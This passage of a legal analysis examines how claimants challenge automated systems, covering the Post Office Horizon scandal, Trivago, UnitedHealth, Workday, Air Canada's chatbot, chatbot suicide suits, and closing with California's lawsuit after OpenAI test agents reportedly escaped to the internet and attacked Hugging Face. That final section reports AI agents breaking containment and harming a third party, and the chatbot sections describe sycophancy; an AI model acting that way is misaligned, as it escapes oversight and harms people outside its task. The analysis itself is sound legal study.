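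Lord Beamish, a longstanding campaigner for the sub-postmasters, told Parliament that the Post Office had spent more than £100 million of public money on its defence. Some of this went on the contract trial and the attempt to remove the judge, so the figure does not measure the cost of inspection alone, but it does show how much a deployer may be willing to spend to avoid losing.

Even then, the court had not decided whether Horizon had caused any particular claimant's shortfall. It had found that Horizon could cause false shortfalls and had done so. A claimant would have needed their branch's audit records and another hearing to prove that a bug had caused, say, a £3,000 shortfall there in one month.

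### The presumption that a computer was working

The convicted sub-postmasters also faced the presumption in English criminal courts that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) sums this up as "the computer is always right" unless someone can show otherwise. If a defendant raises a real doubt, the prosecution has to prove that the system was reliable.

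Until 2000, by contrast, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 made a computer-produced document inadmissible unless the party relying on it showed that the computer had been operating properly or that any fault had not affected the contents. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repeal in 1997, and the repeal took effect while the Post Office was still installing Horizon.

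Under the presumption, defendants needed evidence of a fault to cast doubt on Horizon, but the evidence was in Fujitsu's records, and a court was unlikely to order a search of them without some sign of a fault. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, went on trial in 2010 accused of stealing about £74,000. Her lawyers asked several times for more of the records and did not get them. The Post Office also did not tell her about a bug that Fujitsu had recently documented, which affected about 60 branches. The bug was in the new online version of Horizon, so it did not explain her shortfall, but it would have helped her challenge the claim that Horizon was reliable. The jury convicted her and she went to prison while pregnant. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction and 38 others in 2021 because the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's reliability and disclose what it knew. Parliament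 quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute in 2024.

The presumption was probably not the main cause of these convictions. Regardless of the presumption, prosecutors had a duty to disclose evidence that might help the defence, and the Post Office breached that duty. Section 69 might not have stopped the prosecutions, because courts had made it easy to satisfy. In a 1993 shoplifting case, the House of Lords accepted a store detective's evidence that the tills were working, and Fujitsu's engineers would have been more convincing witnesses.

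Reform has been slow. The ministry asked for views in January 2025, and its page still showed no outcome in September 2026. In February 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed restoring section 69. In Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), she argued that the presumption in effect reverses the burden of proof in some cases, and that a lone defendant cannot "look in the black box". She withdrew the proposal and returned in March with a milder one, under which a court would have to be satisfied that evidence was reliable, but only if someone could reasonably challenge it. She withdrew that too, after the minister indicated plans to use the Criminal Procedure Rules instead of legislation.

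Governments have objected that almost every prosecution now relies on computer evidence to some extent, so a new burden of proof would cause long delays. This objection is serious if the burden would mean calling a software engineer to authenticate every text message, but weaker if the rule covers only systems that generate the accusation themselves, as Horizon did. In a letter recorded in Hansard, the minister said that France requires digital evidence to be shown to be reliable and unaltered, and that German systems must pass formal tests before courts rely on their output.

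The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes the rules, discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer was working, according to its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026). Members approved a narrower change to the rules on hearsay, for ministers to discuss with the peers who had raised the issue. The change is meant to make parties comply with conditions already in the Criminal Justice Act 2003. One of those conditions requires proof that the information a person fed into a machine was accurate, but the same section preserves the presumption that the machine itself was properly set. *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, made at the end of June, did not include the change.

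It also wouldn't help people whom a deployer sues instead of prosecuting. Lord Arbuthnot, another of the sub-postmasters' supporters, asked the minister in March to pursue the civil rules as well, the ones that would matter to someone in Castleton's position.

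## Trivago, UnitedHealth and Workday: claims against companies

The sub-postmasters won their first trial because their contracts limited what the Post Office could demand. Anyone suing a company over an automated system has to find a similar limit, because the main argument against Robodebt does not work against a company.

A welfare agency needs legal power to demand money from people, and the department had none for debts based on averaging alone. A company, by contrast, may do anything the law does not forbid. Suppose a bank divides a student's yearly income by 26, concludes that she earns too little, and refuses her an overdraft. Its estimate of her fortnightly income may be as poor as the department's estimate of Amato's. But no Act requires the bank to find out what she earned in each fortnight first, so she cannot ask a court to declare the refusal invalid. Unlike the Robodebt claimants,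 she also has no refund to claim, because the bank has taken nothing from her.

She needs to show that the bank broke some other rule. The bank might have broken a promise to customers that a person would review every application. Its lending practices might be unconscionable under consumer law, or its system might reject women much more often than men.

### Trivago's "best price"

Trivago told Australian television viewers that its hotel comparison website made it easy "to find the ideal hotel for the best price". Australian consumer law prohibits misleading conduct in business, even if it is unintentional. The consumer regulator, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), sued Trivago in August 2018.

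For each hotel, Trivago's website listed offers from several booking sites and displayed one of them in large green type. Booking sites paid Trivago each time a user clicked on one of their offers, and they bid against each other on the amount. An algorithm scored each offer on the room price, the bid and several other factors, and the offer with the highest score appeared in green. If a booking site bid below a minimum, Trivago did not show its offer, even if it was the cheapest.

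According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Trivago N.V. v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2020), experts for the two sides agreed that 66.8 per cent of listings had a cheaper offer for the same hotel than the green one. The green offer was within 1 per cent of the lowest price in 63.1 per cent of listings, but more than 10 per cent more expensive in about one in nine. Where the green offer was not the cheapest, its booking site had outbid the site with the cheapest offer 95.9 per cent of the time.

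Trivago admitted that its "best price" advertising had been misleading but contested most of the rest of the case. In *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V* (2020), Justice Moshinsky of the Federal Court of Australia held that the website's layout also misled people. Users would think that the offer shown in green was either the cheapest or better in some other way, but in many cases it was neither.

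### What the experts could see

The experts had much better access to the system than most claimants get. They worked with source code, an outline of the program's logic, written descriptions, and data for three dates in four cities. The ACCC's expert, Victor Bajanov, did not at first have the weights, the numbers that set how much each factor counted, so he worked backwards from the results. Trivago's expert, the Harvard computer scientist David Parkes, had them. Both experts gave their evidence in closed court to protect Trivago's commercial secrets. Neither could examine how Trivago calculated a "landing page score" that affected the bids. Trivago called none of its own staff to explain the score, and Justice Moshinsky refused to assume that the score worked as the company had described.

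Even with this access, the experts disagreed about which factors mattered most.

| | Bajanov, for the ACCC | Parkes, for Trivago |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Trained a separate model to predict which offer had appeared in green | Changed the inputs and recorded how the choice changed |
| Importance of the bid | 52.9 to 59.2% | 33.8 to 44.8% |
| Importance of the room price | 0.7 to 1.0% | 45.5 to 60.0% |

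Bajanov compared the problem to a sprint. Age explains a lot about how fast people can run 100 metres, but much less about who wins, because most people were never going to win. Similarly, a high price could rule an offer out, but many of the remaining offers cost almost the same, and the bid usually determined which of them was chosen.

Justice Moshinsky did not need to choose between the experts, because even Parkes ranked the bid as the second most important factor. Trivago appealed, arguing that Bajanov's model was irrelevant because it used only the algorithm's results and ignored the code. The three appeal judges replied that Trivago had offered "no cogent reason beyond assertion" why a court could not infer how an algorithm worked from its output. That reasoning should help claimants in cases about a trained model whose weights a court could not interpret.

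The ACCC could have proved part of its case without any code. Anyone who opened the "More Deals" list could often find a cheaper room, although the list omitted offers that Trivago had filtered out. The code was more useful in answering Trivago's claim that the green offers were better in other ways. The experts agreed that the algorithm did not take features such as free cancellation into account. Trivago argued that it reflected them indirectly, because a booking site would bid more for an attractive offer that people were likely to book. Parkes compared features in three samples of about 30 listings, and the comparison favoured the green offers. Justice Moshinsky was not persuaded, partly because Parkes had not worked out whether the extra features were worth the extra price.

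### A penalty, but no refunds

In 2022 Justice Moshinsky ordered Trivago to pay A$44.7 million. The ACCC had asked for at least A$90 million, and Trivago had proposed no more than A$15 million. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V. (No 2)* (2022), users clicked about 57 million times in under three years on green offers that were not the cheapest.

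The penalty went to the Commonwealth, not to the people who had overpaid. YourLifeChoices' *Trivago fined $45 million for misleading customers on hotel pricing claims* quotes the judge's estimate that consumers lost about A$30 million, and his remark that "no remediation has occurred". The estimated loss averages about 53 cents for each of the 57 million clicks, though only some clicks led to bookings. Consumers can sue over misleading conduct themselves, but few would sue over a loss of a few dollars. The ACCC could also demand information before going to court, and Trivago answered one such request six months before the case began.

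A claim based on a promise is also limited because the company can stop making the promise. Justice Moshinsky's injunction barred Trivago for five years from representing that its green offers were the cheapest or the best when they were not, but it did not stop Trivago from ranking hotels by what booking sites paid.

### Unconscionable systems

Section 21 of the Australian Consumer Law also prohibits unconscionable conduct in supplying goods or services. It can apply to a "system of conduct" even if nobody identifies a particular person who was harmed by it. A claim under this section is closer to the Robodebt argument than a claim about advertising, because the court examines how the company treats people in general.

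The High Court applied the section in *Productivity Partners v ACCC* (2024). A training college had removed two controls meant to stop its recruiters from enrolling people who did not want a course or were unsuited to it. The college argued that its conduct could not be unconscionable because it had not intended such enrolments. The court dismissed its appeal. A lender might face a similar claim if it switched off human review of automated refusals, knowing what errors the reviewers had been catching.

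The section does not expressly require a company to have intended to take advantage of people. But Bant and Paterson (2021), in *Systems of misconduct*, observe that courts tend to look for signs of intention anyway, and struggle to find them when the wrong lies in a company's business system rather than in the acts of one rogue trader. Misfeasance claims face a similar difficulty.

Elise Bant, a law professor, proposes finding a company's intention in the system it runs, an approach she calls "Systems Intentionality". Her *Rethinking Corporate Groups* (2025) argues that a company reveals its state of mind through its "systems of conduct, policies, and practices", so a court need not find an individual with a guilty mind. Two High Court judges, Justices Gordon and Edelman, cited the model in their separate reasons in the college's case, according to Bant's own note, *Productivity Partners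 Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (University of Western Australia, 2024). Her *Rethinking Public Responsibility* extends the idea to governments that automate their work.

The Trivago case shows the difference Bant's approach could make. Justice Moshinsky found that Trivago had designed its algorithm deliberately, in the sense that the design was not accidental. He did not decide whether the company had a guiltier state of mind, and doubted that the ACCC had enough evidence to prove it. Under Bant's approach, the minimum bid and the weight given to bids would themselves be evidence that Trivago meant to favour the booking sites that paid most.

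The approach is less convincing for a trained model. Somebody at Trivago had to decide to set a minimum bid, but a company that trains a hiring model on its past decisions may not know that the model marks down people who have taken time off to raise children. If a court infers intention from that result alone, it treats the company's carelessness in not testing the model as an intention to disadvantage those people. The inference is much fairer once the company has seen the results and kept using the model, but then the important evidence is what people in the company saw.

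Other academics find fault with the law of unconscionable conduct. Giancaspro (2024), in *Pushing Equity's Envelope*, describes an "opaque line" between merely immoral and unlawful behaviour, with price gouging often on the lawful side. Felstead (2022) argues that Parliament should replace the prohibition with a new one. By contrast, Cheong and Zou think that the "system of conduct" provision could fill gaps in the law on contracts made by algorithms. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) warns companies that they may struggle to defend outcomes they cannot explain. That is sensible advice, but a claimant would still have to show that the conduct was unconscionable, and a company being unable to explain a decision does not establish that.

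### UnitedHealth's promise that doctors would decide

In the United States, the families of two dead patients sued the insurer UnitedHealth in 2023. The patients had Medicare Advantage plans, through which private insurers provide federal health cover, mainly to older people. The families say UnitedHealth used a tool called nH Predict to forecast how long a patient would need care after leaving hospital, then refused to pay for care beyond that period. According to Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, they allege that the tool overrode doctors' decisions.

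In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of their claims because federal Medicare law displaces much of state law. According to AGG's *UnitedHealthcare Must Face State Law Claims in Class Action Suit*, the dismissed claims included unjust enrichment (the most promising ground in the Robodebt litigation), insurance bad faith and unfair insurance practices. Deciding these claims would have drawn the court into matters that the Medicare Act regulates.

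Two claims survived, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith that US law implies into contracts. UnitedHealth's plan documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions on claims. The court can decide whether the company kept to that statement without ruling on what Medicare should cover. The judge later confirmed that the claimants' case was limited to breaches of the plan documents.

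This leaves the plaintiffs with an oddly narrow case. They can object that software made the decision, but not that the decision was medically wrong. If UnitedHealth's documents had not mentioned doctors, the company might have used the same forecasts in the same way without breaking any promise.

UnitedHealth says the case rests on a "faulty premise" because it does not use nH Predict to decide coverage. The source code could not settle that dispute, because even if it showed how the tool forecast 17 days, it would not show whether the doctor who stopped payment on day 17 had read the patient's file or simply accepted the forecast. The better evidence is how the company trained, paid and disciplined the people involved.

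UnitedHealth proposed that the two sides begin by exchanging evidence only on whether the tool had replaced doctors in the named patients' cases. The court refused in September 2025. In the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), dated 9 March, a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over, among other things:

- documents on how nH Predict works, what its developers hoped to achieve, and whether they designed it to supplant doctors' decisions, together with the developers' names;
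- policies and training materials for nursing facility claims from January 2017, two and a half years before UnitedHealth says it began using the tool;
- the savings on this kind of care that it projected when it bought naviHealth, the company behind the tool;
- performance, pay and disciplinary records for the staff and medical directors who recommended how much care to cover;
- the records of its internal AI Review Board on the tool, and documents from government investigations.

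The judge did not order UnitedHealth to produce the data, rules, source code or medical guidelines the tool is based on, because she was not persuaded that they were relevant to a contract claim. ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* takes the order as a sign that courts may require companies to disclose the inner workings of such tools, but the order covers documents describing how the tool works, not its code. Chipman and Graham (2026), in *AI in insurance coverage decisions*, more accurately link the order's scope to whether the insurer had kept its contractual promises.

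The older records make it possible to compare the company's practice before and after it adopted the tool. The order cites a US Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's rate of refusing this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase is useful circumstantial evidence, but the company may have changed other things at the same time.

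Proving the breach might not be enough to win compensation. If a doctor reading the file would also have refused further care, using software instead may not have caused the patient any loss. To show that the forecasts were too short, the claimants may want the data that the judge withheld.

The parties were still arguing about damages in August 2026, when UnitedHealth asked to add a "filed-rate" defence. Broadly, this defence stops customers from using a lawsuit to change a price that a regulator has approved. The company said it had not previously understood how the claimants calculated their losses. The claimants answered in the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that the deadline for new defences had passed more than a year earlier. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota had reset the timetable for class certification in May, in its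 *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026).

### Workday and the employer's agent

Workday sells software that employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley applied for jobs through it without success, and sued Workday in 2023. He alleged that the software screened people out because of their race, age or disability, a claim that does not depend on a promise.

US employment discrimination law is aimed mainly at employers, which are the deployers here, so Mobley had to explain why it should also cover their supplier, Workday. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) records that he called Workday an employment agency or, failing that, an indirect employer or an employer's agent. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case continue on the agent theory. The statutes count an employer's agent as an employer, and Mobley alleged that employers had delegated part of deciding whom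 to reject to Workday. Workday's liability depends on whether it did the employers' job for them, not on involvement with the state, as the Michigan contractors' liability did.

The judge had to assume that Mobley's allegations were true, so she did not find that Workday was in fact anyone's agent. Workday still denies that it was, saying that each employer's recruiters decide whom to turn down. It also says that a court could only decide job by job whether Workday acted as an agent.

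### Disparate impact

US law recognises two main kinds of discrimination claim. One requires proof that the employer treated someone worse because of race, age or another protected characteristic. That is difficult to prove when a model made the recommendation, because a model has no motive and the people who bought it may not have intended to discriminate. The other, disparate impact, requires no proof of motive. The claimant identifies a practice that appears neutral and shows that it disproportionately excludes a protected group. The employer can then defend the practice by showing, in a race case, that it is related to the job and necessary for the business or, in an age case, that it rests on a reasonable factor other than age.

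This suits claims about opaque systems, because the claimant has to show how the system affects people but not how it works. A company that cannot say what its model measures may also struggle to show that the model measures fitness for the job.

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate impact when they enforce civil rights law, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports. The order applies to agencies such as the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which had earlier filed a brief supporting Mobley, but it does not prevent individuals from suing.

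Workday also argued that job applicants, unlike employees, cannot bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination statute. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have taken that view. Judge Lin ruled against Workday, and in July 2026 she refused to let it appeal before the case ends, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. In June she had let claims under California law go ahead because Workday has its headquarters there.

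### From one applicant to 15,000

On 16 May 2025 Judge Lin certified a collective for the age claims. A collective is like a class action, except that people have to opt in. Workday objected that its tools affected applicants differently at each employer. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) says the judge found a "unified policy" in the use of Workday's system to score, sort, rank or screen applicants. The applicants' common injury was losing the chance to compete on equal terms, so differences in their qualifications did not matter at that stage. Workday suggested that the group might include hundreds of millions of people. Judge Lin answered that allegedly widespread discrimination was no reason not to tell people about the case.

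The certification was only preliminary, and according to Labor and Employment Law Insights, the claimants' burden at that stage was light, close to showing that their allegations were plausible. People who had applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020 and were 40 or older when they applied had until March 2026 to join.

More than 15,000 people joined the age collective against Workday. The claimants have since also asked to represent nationwide classes of applicants, alleging discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises two filings of 10 November, in which Workday opposed those classes and asked the judge to break up the age collective. Workday says that for most of the 15,000 there is no evidence that its AI features scored them. It adds that the three features in dispute came from two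 companies and that each customer chooses whether to switch them on. The claimants' statistical expert did not analyse age, because the data the claimants had obtained did not include it, and declined to give an opinion on causation.

Judge Lin has not ruled on these arguments by Workday. But a disparate impact claim about age requires comparing older and younger applicants, so the lack of age data is a serious problem.

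### Which statistics would prove the case

A total for all applicants would not be enough. In the invented figures below, a screening tool treats older and younger people identically within each job.

| | Younger applicants | Passed | Older applicants | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job A, where the tool passes 40% | 800 | 320 | 200 | 80 |
| Job B, where the tool passes 10% | 200 | 20 | 800 | 80 |
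| Both jobs | 1,000 | 340 (34%) | 1,000 | 160 (16%) |

Older applicants pass less than half as often overall, but only because more of them applied for the job that was harder to get. US regulators have traditionally treated a pass rate below four-fifths of the most successful group's as a warning sign. The ratio here is 47 per cent, but it would still not be evidence against the tool. The claimants need the figures for each job, or at least for groups of similar jobs.

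They also need to separate the tool's effect from the recruiter's, which requires knowing which applicants the tool scored, what scores it gave them, how old they were and whether they advanced. All of this would come from the records of Workday and its customers, not from the model's code or weights.

Applicants' ages are the hardest data to get. The people in the collective know their own ages, but all of them were at least 40, so they cannot provide data on younger applicants for comparison. An expert could estimate other applicants' ages from the graduation dates on their CVs, but this would introduce errors, particularly for people who went to university late or left the dates out.

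Workday says that 112 of the employers named in the claimants' statements had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 had not, and that applicants to both groups reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence. Those statements prove little about the tool either way, because people who were hired had no reason to join the case. But the employers without the feature could serve as a control group. If the gap in outcomes between older and younger applicants widened at an employer after it switched the feature on, and did not widen at similar employers that left it off, the feature would be the likely cause.

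The claimants could also have an expert test the tool by submitting pairs of CVs that differ only in clues to age, such as a graduation year, and comparing the scores. Parkes used a similar method when he altered the inputs to Trivago's algorithm. The expert would need permission, or a court order, to run the software, but would not have to read its code. The results would cover only the versions and settings tested, and Workday says that more than 11,500 organisations use its products.

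A group of 15,000 can afford this work, but someone who missed out on one job hardly can. On 9 March 2027, Judge Lin is due to hear argument on whether the collective should continue and whether to certify the wider classes.

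## Chatbots and AI agents: claims where no stated rule exists

The applicants suing Workday can compare pass rates across thousands of decisions, because every applicant either advanced or did not. Each chatbot user has a different conversation, so there is no obvious pass rate to compare.

Most current chatbots run on a language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text to predict the next word. It usually picks each word partly at random from the likelier ones, so the same question can get a right answer one time and a wrong answer the next. The answer also depends on what the user typed earlier, what the system has stored about them, and whether the developer has updated the model. The deployer may rent the model from another company and not know why a customer received a particular answer.

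Amato's barristers could compare the department's arithmetic with the text of the Social Security Act, but nobody at an airline has written down a formula for how its chatbot answers refund questions.

Randomness also makes it harder to prove what happened. Suppose a chatbot gives the wrong refund deadline in 2 per cent of conversations. A company that repeats the customer's question ten times has about an 82 per cent chance of never seeing the mistake, and a customer who repeats it 100 times still has about a 13 per cent chance. Yet over a million such conversations, about 20,000 people would get the wrong deadline. A saved copy of the original conversation is therefore far better evidence than an attempt to reproduce it.

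A claimant can still challenge a chatbot's answer if it was false and cost someone money. They can also challenge the deployer's decisions, such as what it tested, what it told customers and when it released the system. Deployers also write some rules that a judge can read without understanding the model's weights, including instructions in ordinary English that the model receives before each conversation and filters that block replies on forbidden subjects.

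### Moffatt and the bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website that day to book a flight from Vancouver. According to the airline's chatbot, a passenger who had already travelled could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt relied on the reply, paid full fare both ways and applied for the reduction within a week. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides could not agree on a refund.

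Moffatt, who had no lawyer, took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal as a small claim. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated it as a case of negligent misrepresentation and set out what Moffatt had to prove.

1. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care.
2. It made a statement that was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
3. It made the statement negligently.
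4. Moffatt reasonably relied on it.
5. That reliance caused a loss.

The duty followed from the relationship between a business and its customer. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Rivers read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He rejected it because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the site. He also saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another.

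Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was, and Rivers did not need to know to decide the case. The exchange took place shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot may well have been an older type that selects from prepared replies, but his reasoning would apply equally to a language model. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, calls the decision an incremental development from earlier law on companies' pre-programmed tools.

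The decision's reasoning is thinnest on negligence. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, but he did not identify what a careful airline would have done differently. In effect, he inferred carelessness from a wrong answer that the airline could not justify. A court might require more proof of carelessness if the chatbot were wrong once in 10,000 conversations and the airline could show how it had tested the system. Moffatt could also show unusually clearly that the answer was wrong, because the airline's actual policy was one click away.

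Moffatt was awarded C$650.88, the difference between what he had paid and the bereavement fares. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02. The fares and taxes listed in the decision give a difference of C$670.88, but two addition errors reduced the award by C$20. Air Canada produced no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been, and Rivers assumed that any such evidence would not have helped the airline. A claimant could ask for the same inference against a deployer that withholds records about its chatbot.

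The *Moffatt* decision does not bind any court. Business Law Today notes that it "is not a court decision" but considers it a helpful reminder that companies remain liable for their AI tools. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, calls it "a low-level decision" that analysed the problem rather superficially, but expects many similar cases.

### Garcia: the app as a product

Moffatt needed only a screenshot and two receipts to prove the claim. Families who blame a chatbot for a death usually cannot point to a single false statement, and the harm they describe built up over months of conversation.

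Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to invented characters on the chatbot service Character.AI. That October she sued its owner, Character Technologies, along with the company's founders and Google.

Her main claims came from product liability, the law that makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defective goods. A product can be defective because its design is unreasonably dangerous or because the maker failed to warn of a danger. A strict liability claim does not require proof that the maker was careless. But product liability traditionally covers things such as cars and ladders, and courts have generally refused to apply it to the ideas in a book.

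In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the case continue. She treated the app as a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app itself rather than from ideas or expressions within it. Failing to check users' ages, for example, is a defect in the app regardless of what any character wrote. The defendants also argued that the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects free speech, barred the claims because users have a right to receive the characters' output. The judge was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the output was speech.

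This lets claimants sue without explaining why the model produced a particular sentence. The distinction may be hard to maintain, though, because a chatbot's flattering manner exists only in the words it produces, and a company can answer that a complaint about manner is a complaint about speech. The court ruled before hearing any evidence, and its ruling does not bind other judges. Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no appeal court reviewed the ruling.

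State governments have since made similar complaints. Kentucky's lawsuit against Character Technologies was the first by a state over an AI chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). The state alleges that the service's human-like design and inadequate safeguards exposed minors to harm.

### Raine: design choices and their consequences

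Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after discussing it with ChatGPT over several months. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) contains claims for defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence, and for wrongful death and unfair competition.

Some of the allegations concern choices people at OpenAI made. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the parents say the company had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. They can try to prove that from settings, test results and staff messages. In their *First Amended Complaint*, they also allege that ChatGPT "wasn't just providing information" and was cultivating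 a relationship with their son. That allegation helps them present the case as one about design, because a relationship depends on features such as memory and tone that extend beyond any one reply.

Lawyers for other families list those features in papers attached to the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The features include a memory that stores intimate details, a human-like manner, and sycophancy, meaning a tendency to agree with and flatter the user. Someone had to decide to build the memory. Sycophancy is harder to attribute to a decision, because it can emerge from training on answers that people rated highly. But a company can measure it. OpenAI was at least able to detect the problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT too flattering.

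OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. In its November 2025 answer, it said that he had misused the product in breach of its terms, that he had been at risk before he used it, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that, in a case over a mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack.

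The misuse defence is the weaker of the arguments in *Raine*, since manufacturers have to allow for misuse they can reasonably foresee, and teenagers in distress are among the most likely users of a chatbot that is always available. Causation is a more serious problem for the parents, who have to connect the design with their son's death when other influences on him may also have mattered.

California law makes it somewhat easier for claimants to prove that a design was defective. Under *Barker v Lull Engineering*, a 1978 state Supreme Court decision, they can show that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Or they can show that its design caused the injury, and the manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. In many other American states, the claimant must propose a safer design that the manufacturer could reasonably have used. That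 difference may decide a case about an opaque system, because only the company can build and test another version.

In February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated *Raine* with eleven other California suits so that one judge could manage them together. OpenAI supported this and the Raines opposed it. Murphy also paused the cases until a coordinating judge took over, and until then nobody could ask a court to rule on whether the claims were legally sound. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reports that the number of suits had reached about two dozen by July and that lawyers expected 50 or more. The coordinating judge was then still planning how to proceed.

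In a related federal case, the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, says that ChatGPT contributed to his suicide. The coordinated state case concerns his mother's death. Judge Richard Seeborg declined in April 2026 to halt the federal suit, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The state and federal courts may therefore disagree on whether the same chatbot was defective.

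Several states have chosen legal claims that avoid much of the difficulty of proving causation. Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, their main charge is that the company made unfounded claims about the safety of its products. As in the Trivago case, a court can compare a company's statements with its conduct and with what happened, without deciding why a model produced a particular reply. Florida had sued in June on broader grounds, including negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

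### California's case over escaped agents

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by itself, for example by running programs or using websites. In July 2026, hundreds of agents that OpenAI was testing reached the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Hugging Face, the injured party, had never used the agents or agreed to any terms, and OpenAI was both the developer and the deployer.

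California is suing under its Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices, and for public nuisance, a claim traditionally used against activities that endanger the community at large. It has not sued for negligence, but much of its argument resembles a negligence case. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* contends that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

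Most of the allegations concern decisions by the company. The table sorts the main ones by the evidence they would probably need.

| California's allegation | Likely evidence | Does it require evidence about the model? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI deliberately left out or removed safeguards during testing | Test plans, approvals, staff testimony | No |
| The test environment was flawed and exploitable | Network records and security experts | No, mostly conventional computer security |
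| OpenAI missed or ignored signs in earlier weeks that agents had escaped | Logs, alerts and messages | No |
| It told the public that testing was under strict control | Its statements, compared with its practice | No |
| It knew that its models behaved unpredictably and destructively | Earlier test reports and incident records | Partly, if OpenAI disputes what they meant |
| It has lost control of agents more than 80 times | Its own admission to the Attorney General | Partly, to establish what happened each time |

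OpenAI may also dispute whether better safeguards would have prevented the attack. If the test computers had had no working route to the internet, the agents could not have reached Hugging Face, whatever was happening inside the model. Someone could establish this from a network diagram. Showing that a model trained more thoroughly to refuse cyberattacks would have stayed within its limits is much harder, because experts would probably have to run the old and new versions many times under similar conditions.

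Foreseeability does not require detailed knowledge of the model. It would be enough for OpenAI to know that the agents might escape and attack somebody, even if nobody there could predict that they would choose Hugging Face or how they would get in. The models' unpredictability helps the state, because a company that knows it cannot predict a system has more reason to contain it. In a misfeasance case like the one in Robodebt, by contrast, officials who did not understand a system could rely on their ignorance.

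OpenAI has responded publicly, but no court has yet ruled on any defence. In a statement quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the company says it has published a technical report and a separate independent report, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. It also says the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

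That last point could hurt OpenAI as well as help it. If every lab had noticed the problem, an escape was easier to foresee. But if no lab had a reliable solution, OpenAI can argue that it did not fall below any accepted standard. American courts treat an industry's usual practice as evidence of reasonable care, though they can find a whole industry careless. Four nonprofit groups are already suing other labs as well as OpenAI. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), dated four days before California's, names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX companies as defendants.

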